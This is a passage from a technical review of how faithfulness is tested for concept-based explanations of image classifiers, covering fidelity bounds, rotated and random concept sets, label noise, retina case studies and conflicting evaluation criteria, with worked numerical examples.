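L is the most that the output of the later part of the network can change per unit of change in the activations. The fidelity error comes from decoding the concepts and running g on the result. The best possible way of getting from concepts to output can't have a larger error, so the first inequality holds. The second inequality is the limit already shown for the two-unit network, where L was 2. If L is 10 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the output may be off by 2, which could easily change the prediction if the two highest class scores are only 1 apart. The errors are root-mean-square averages, so the output may be further off for some inputs.

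To see how much this limit overstates the fidelity error, the researchers applied five methods to ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The actual error was about a quarter of the limit at the last layer before the class scores, and about a tenth at the layer before the network averages over image positions. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores, and errors at different positions partly cancelled out when averaged.

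These fractions were nearly the same for all five methods, so on this network the methods that rebuilt the activations better also preserved the outputs better. Bhusal and colleagues had found the opposite for ICE, CRAFT and FACE. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because FACE trains its concepts to preserve predictions, and ICE and CRAFT build their tables from different parts of an image. Together, the results show that reconstruction error is a safer guide to how well outputs are preserved when the methods compared are otherwise alike.

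Kůr and colleagues also trained new functions to predict the outputs from the concepts, but these reduced the error by at most about 9%. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from information that the concepts left out, though a better function might reduce the error further.

### When contributions add up

Insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input are three ways to estimate how much each concept contributed to a class score. Insertion measures how much the score rises when one concept is added to an empty set. Occlusion measures how much the score falls when one concept is removed from the full set. Gradient-times-input multiplies a concept's strength by the score's sensitivity to it.

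Kůr and colleagues prove that the three rules agree if the surrogate's score is a weighted sum of the concept strengths plus a constant. The contributions and the constant then add up exactly to the surrogate's score. Most of the factorisation methods meet this condition at the last layer if the score is the raw class score, not a probability.

The contributions add up to the original network's score only if the fidelity error is also zero. In the earlier ICE example, 0.4 of the network's score came from the remainder and belonged to no concept.

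The rules can disagree at earlier layers. Suppose the score is the product of two concept strengths and both are 1, so the score is 1. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, because the score is 0 when only one is present. Occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, because removing either one reduces the score to 0. Gradient-times-input also gives each a contribution of 1. The contributions therefore add up to 0 under insertion and 2 under the other two rules, although the score is 1.

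Such cases also have a limit, but it was of little use in practice. With a nonlinear decoder on ResNet-50, it was several hundred times larger than the real gap between the summed contributions and the network's scores. Gradient-times-input came closest to the surrogate's own scores, differing from them by 0.06 to 0.25, compared with 0.78 to 4.46 for the other two rules.

### Perfect scores for the wrong concepts

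If the decoder reconstructs the activations perfectly, every error in the chain is zero. But many different sets of concepts allow perfect reconstruction, including any rotation of the layer's own axes.

In the layer with one unit for wheels and one for sky, the "car" score is twice the first activation. The vectors A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (−0.8, 0.6) can replace the two axes, since they are also at right angles and have length 1. For the photograph with activations (3, 4), the strength of A is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the strength of B is −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. Adding 5 × A and 0 × B gives back (3, 4). In the "car" score, A has a weight of 1.2 and B has a weight of −1.6.

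| Activations | Contributions of wheel and sky | Contributions of A and B | "Car" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 6 + 0 | 6 + 0 | 6 |
| (0, 4) | 0 + 0 | 3.84 − 3.84 | 0 |

Both sets are complete, reproduce the network's output, and give contributions that add up. But A mixes wheels with sky, and B is high when there is sky without wheels. For the second photograph, explaining the output with A and B would give two strong reasons that cancel out, when the network has only detected no wheels. Every other angle gives another complete pair, so there are infinitely many.

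Extra requirements narrow the choice. Non-negative factorisation would rule out B, because B would have a negative strength in a photograph with wheels and no sky. Preferring explanations that use few concepts would also favour the original pair, because the "car" score depends only on wheels. But the researcher chooses these requirements. If the later part of the network also computed a "road trip" score as 0.6 × wheel + 0.8 × sky, that score would depend only on A. Kůr and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean.

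### Random concepts as a control

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that even a set of random concepts can be complete. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds a concept layer to a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The layer turns the network's activations into concept scores, and a new classifier learns to predict the class from those scores alone.

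The researchers gave some of these layers random directions that represented no concept. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of random directions grew. Layers with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, bird photographs and a set of artificial pictures.

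This happens because the new classifier can combine the random concepts to recover the original class scores. Suppose the random concepts in the two-unit layer are a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. For (3, 4) they are 7 and −1, which add up to 6, the "car" score. The same addition works for every picture, because (a₁ + a₂) + (a₁ − a₂) = 2a₁. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if a layer's activations vary along only m directions, m random concepts are almost certainly enough to reproduce the original predictions exactly. For example, 50 random concepts would almost certainly be enough for a layer with 2,000 units whose activations vary along only 50 directions. The proof assumes that the original class scores are weighted sums of the activations, as they are at the last layer of most classifiers.

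High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a concept layer represents what its labels describe, because accuracy can't distinguish meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. Meaningful concepts may still be useful. Earlier tests with random networks and partly random sparse autoencoders had found a similar weakness in readability scores.

One response is to remove the new classifier. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores images and class names on the same list of concepts and chooses the class whose scores best match the image's. The model was on average 3.94% less accurate than CLIP, the model it builds on, after training for a particular dataset. But that training adjusts the concept scores to improve classification, so the design doesn't guarantee that each score matches its label.

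### Pictures with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the concepts directly, using artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They fitted concept layers using examples or labels of varying quality. They then predicted each picture's class both with a trained classifier and with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. With 36 classes, guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

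| How the concept layer learned | Concepts right on the task's pictures | Trained classifier right | Fixed rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own pictures, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Pictures of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns showing the concept | 77% | 100% | 21% |
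| Task's own pictures, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfectly accurate every time, so its accuracy didn't reveal any of the failures. The row for abstract patterns resembles common practice, since people who use concept vectors often collect their example pictures from outside the network's own task.

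The share of correct concepts can also be misleading. With labels from Grounding DINO, it was 85%, but the fixed rule did barely better than guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a layer that always predicts "absent" would be right most of the time without identifying any concept that is present.

Even with the best layer and perfectly accurate concepts, the trained classifier still used extra information that had leaked into the concept scores. Accurate concepts therefore don't guarantee that a prediction depends only on them.

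Random mistakes in the labels did little harm, while mistakes by other models often did a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues show mathematically that labelling errors cause no harm if they are unrelated to the layer's activations. If a model says "boat" whenever it sees water, the concept layer learns that water is a sign of boats. Scattered mistakes mostly average out. (Random flips don't quite meet the condition, since they can only remove a label that is correct or add one that isn't. This pulls the concept scores towards the middle but doesn't make one concept resemble another.)

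They also propose two warning signs. One is how easily a simple classifier can tell the pictures used to define the concepts from the pictures in the task. Across the sets of artificial pictures, this measure had a correlation of over 0.9 with the change in the concepts' error rate between the two groups of pictures. It is practical because it requires no concept labels for the task.

The other sign is the correlation between labelling errors and activations, which was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The researchers conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, but the differences are tiny, and its labels gave by far the worst result with the fixed rule. The correlation ignores how large the errors are, so on its own it is a poor way to choose between labelling models.

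In this work, a concept layer is "faithful" if it predicts the correct concept labels as well as possible. Meeting this standard is closer to showing that a concept can be read from the layer than to showing that the network uses it.

### One concept at a time

An average over many concepts can hide differences in their reliability. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) as separate concepts on 40 photographs of the retina. The concept scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision–language model, which answers written questions about a picture.

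The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different regions blacked out. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they had blacked out and how much the concept's score changed. The table gives the range across four datasets.

| Concept | MedSAM | Vision–language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
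| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither system was consistently better. The vision–language model's results were statistically significant for vessels on all four datasets, but not for lesions on any of them. MedSAM's results were significant in only three of twelve cases.

Another test added a date or a logo to the photographs and measured how much of each explanation stayed the same, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a date added, the vision–language model's explanations for lesions scored at least 0.98, although covering the lesions had not reliably changed the model's lesion score. Stability can't replace a test of faithfulness, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable even if it is unfaithful. With a logo added, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored 0.91 or more on three datasets but 0.45 on the fourth.

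The samples are small, with ten photographs from each dataset, and no real retina has large black patches. The test also examines only the systems' outputs, not their hidden units. It can show that a "vessels" score responds to vessels, but not that a diagnosis depends on them.

### Predicting the network

Unlike these tests, the prediction tests of Colin and colleagues show whether an explanation helps people. Participants had to learn something about the network that held beyond the images they had studied, so simply finding the explanations attractive would not help. HIVE's participants instead judged whether predictions were right, which also requires knowing the correct answer.

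CRAFT's success in the husky and leaf tests is some of the best evidence that people can learn something true about a network from concepts.

CRAFT's failure with foxes is harder to interpret, because the test measures faithfulness and understandability together. The method may have missed what the network used to tell the foxes apart, or it may have found the right features in a form that people couldn't apply.

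The husky classifier relied heavily on a single cue, the background, so any explanation that drew people's attention there might have helped them, even if it misdescribed how the network used that cue. Showing some participants explanations from a different classifier would be one way to check this. If these helped just as much, the benefit would come from a hint about the pictures rather than an accurate account of this network.

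Such studies need many participants. Kůr and colleagues point to *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which instead uses a language model to try to predict the classifier's output. This makes the test easier to repeat, but a language model may be able to use explanations that people find baffling. Kůr and colleagues also cite *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders in which better scores on indirect measures did not necessarily lead to better scores on practical ones.

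### Why the tests disagree

Researchers have called concepts "faithful" when they preserve a prediction, when removing them changes it, or when they match the correct labels. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that people should expect such differences because the word leaves several choices open. Their paper covers explanations that score or select input features, but the same problem arises with concepts.

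One constructed case has four features and a model score of 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations assign different importance to the features and are evaluated on three common criteria. One criterion compares the assigned importances with the effects of removing single features. The other two use only the two highest-ranked features.

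| Explanation's importances | Top two features | Squared error for single removals (lower is better) | Score with only the top two (higher is better) | Drop without the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on a different measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, the second selects the pair that gives the highest score on its own, and the third selects the pair whose removal lowers the score most. Insertion and deletion tests of concepts also measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong, as they did when LAD scored better than FACE on one and worse on the other.

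Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might measure the same quantity with different errors, or they might share a general idea that is too incomplete to apply without further choices. They favour the last. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important features doesn't specify what is being claimed. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, that they are enough to produce it, or that changing each would have an effect of a certain size.

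Eight existing criteria can be expressed in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation should guide these choices. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to a risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and frequent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and heavy card use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and frequent applications. Yet fixing either the short history or the heavy card use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either problem in the notice.

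Concept-based methods also differ in how they count an effect that several concepts produce together. ConceptSHAP divides the effect among the concepts, while CRAFT's Sobol indices count it in full for each. ConceptSHAP may suit someone who wants to divide responsibility for a prediction, and CRAFT may suit someone looking for a single change that would alter it.

Testers could misuse this argument to justify choosing whichever criterion gives the best result. It also doesn't justify using a poor measurement, such as a description score that stays high when half of the correct labels are missing. Shanklin and colleagues want testers to state their choices and justify them for the intended use. Doing so before seeing the results would make it harder to choose a criterion because it gives a good result.

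To test the claim that a classifier depends on stripes to recognise zebras, a tester could specify the layer, the stripe direction and the way of removing it. The tester could then compare the effect with that of removing an equally large amount of a random direction from the same activations. The claim would pass if removing the stripe direction lowered the "zebra" score more than removing the random one, on average, over 1,000 new photographs that the network labels "zebra". A claim that stripes alone are enough for the network to answer "zebra" would need a different test.
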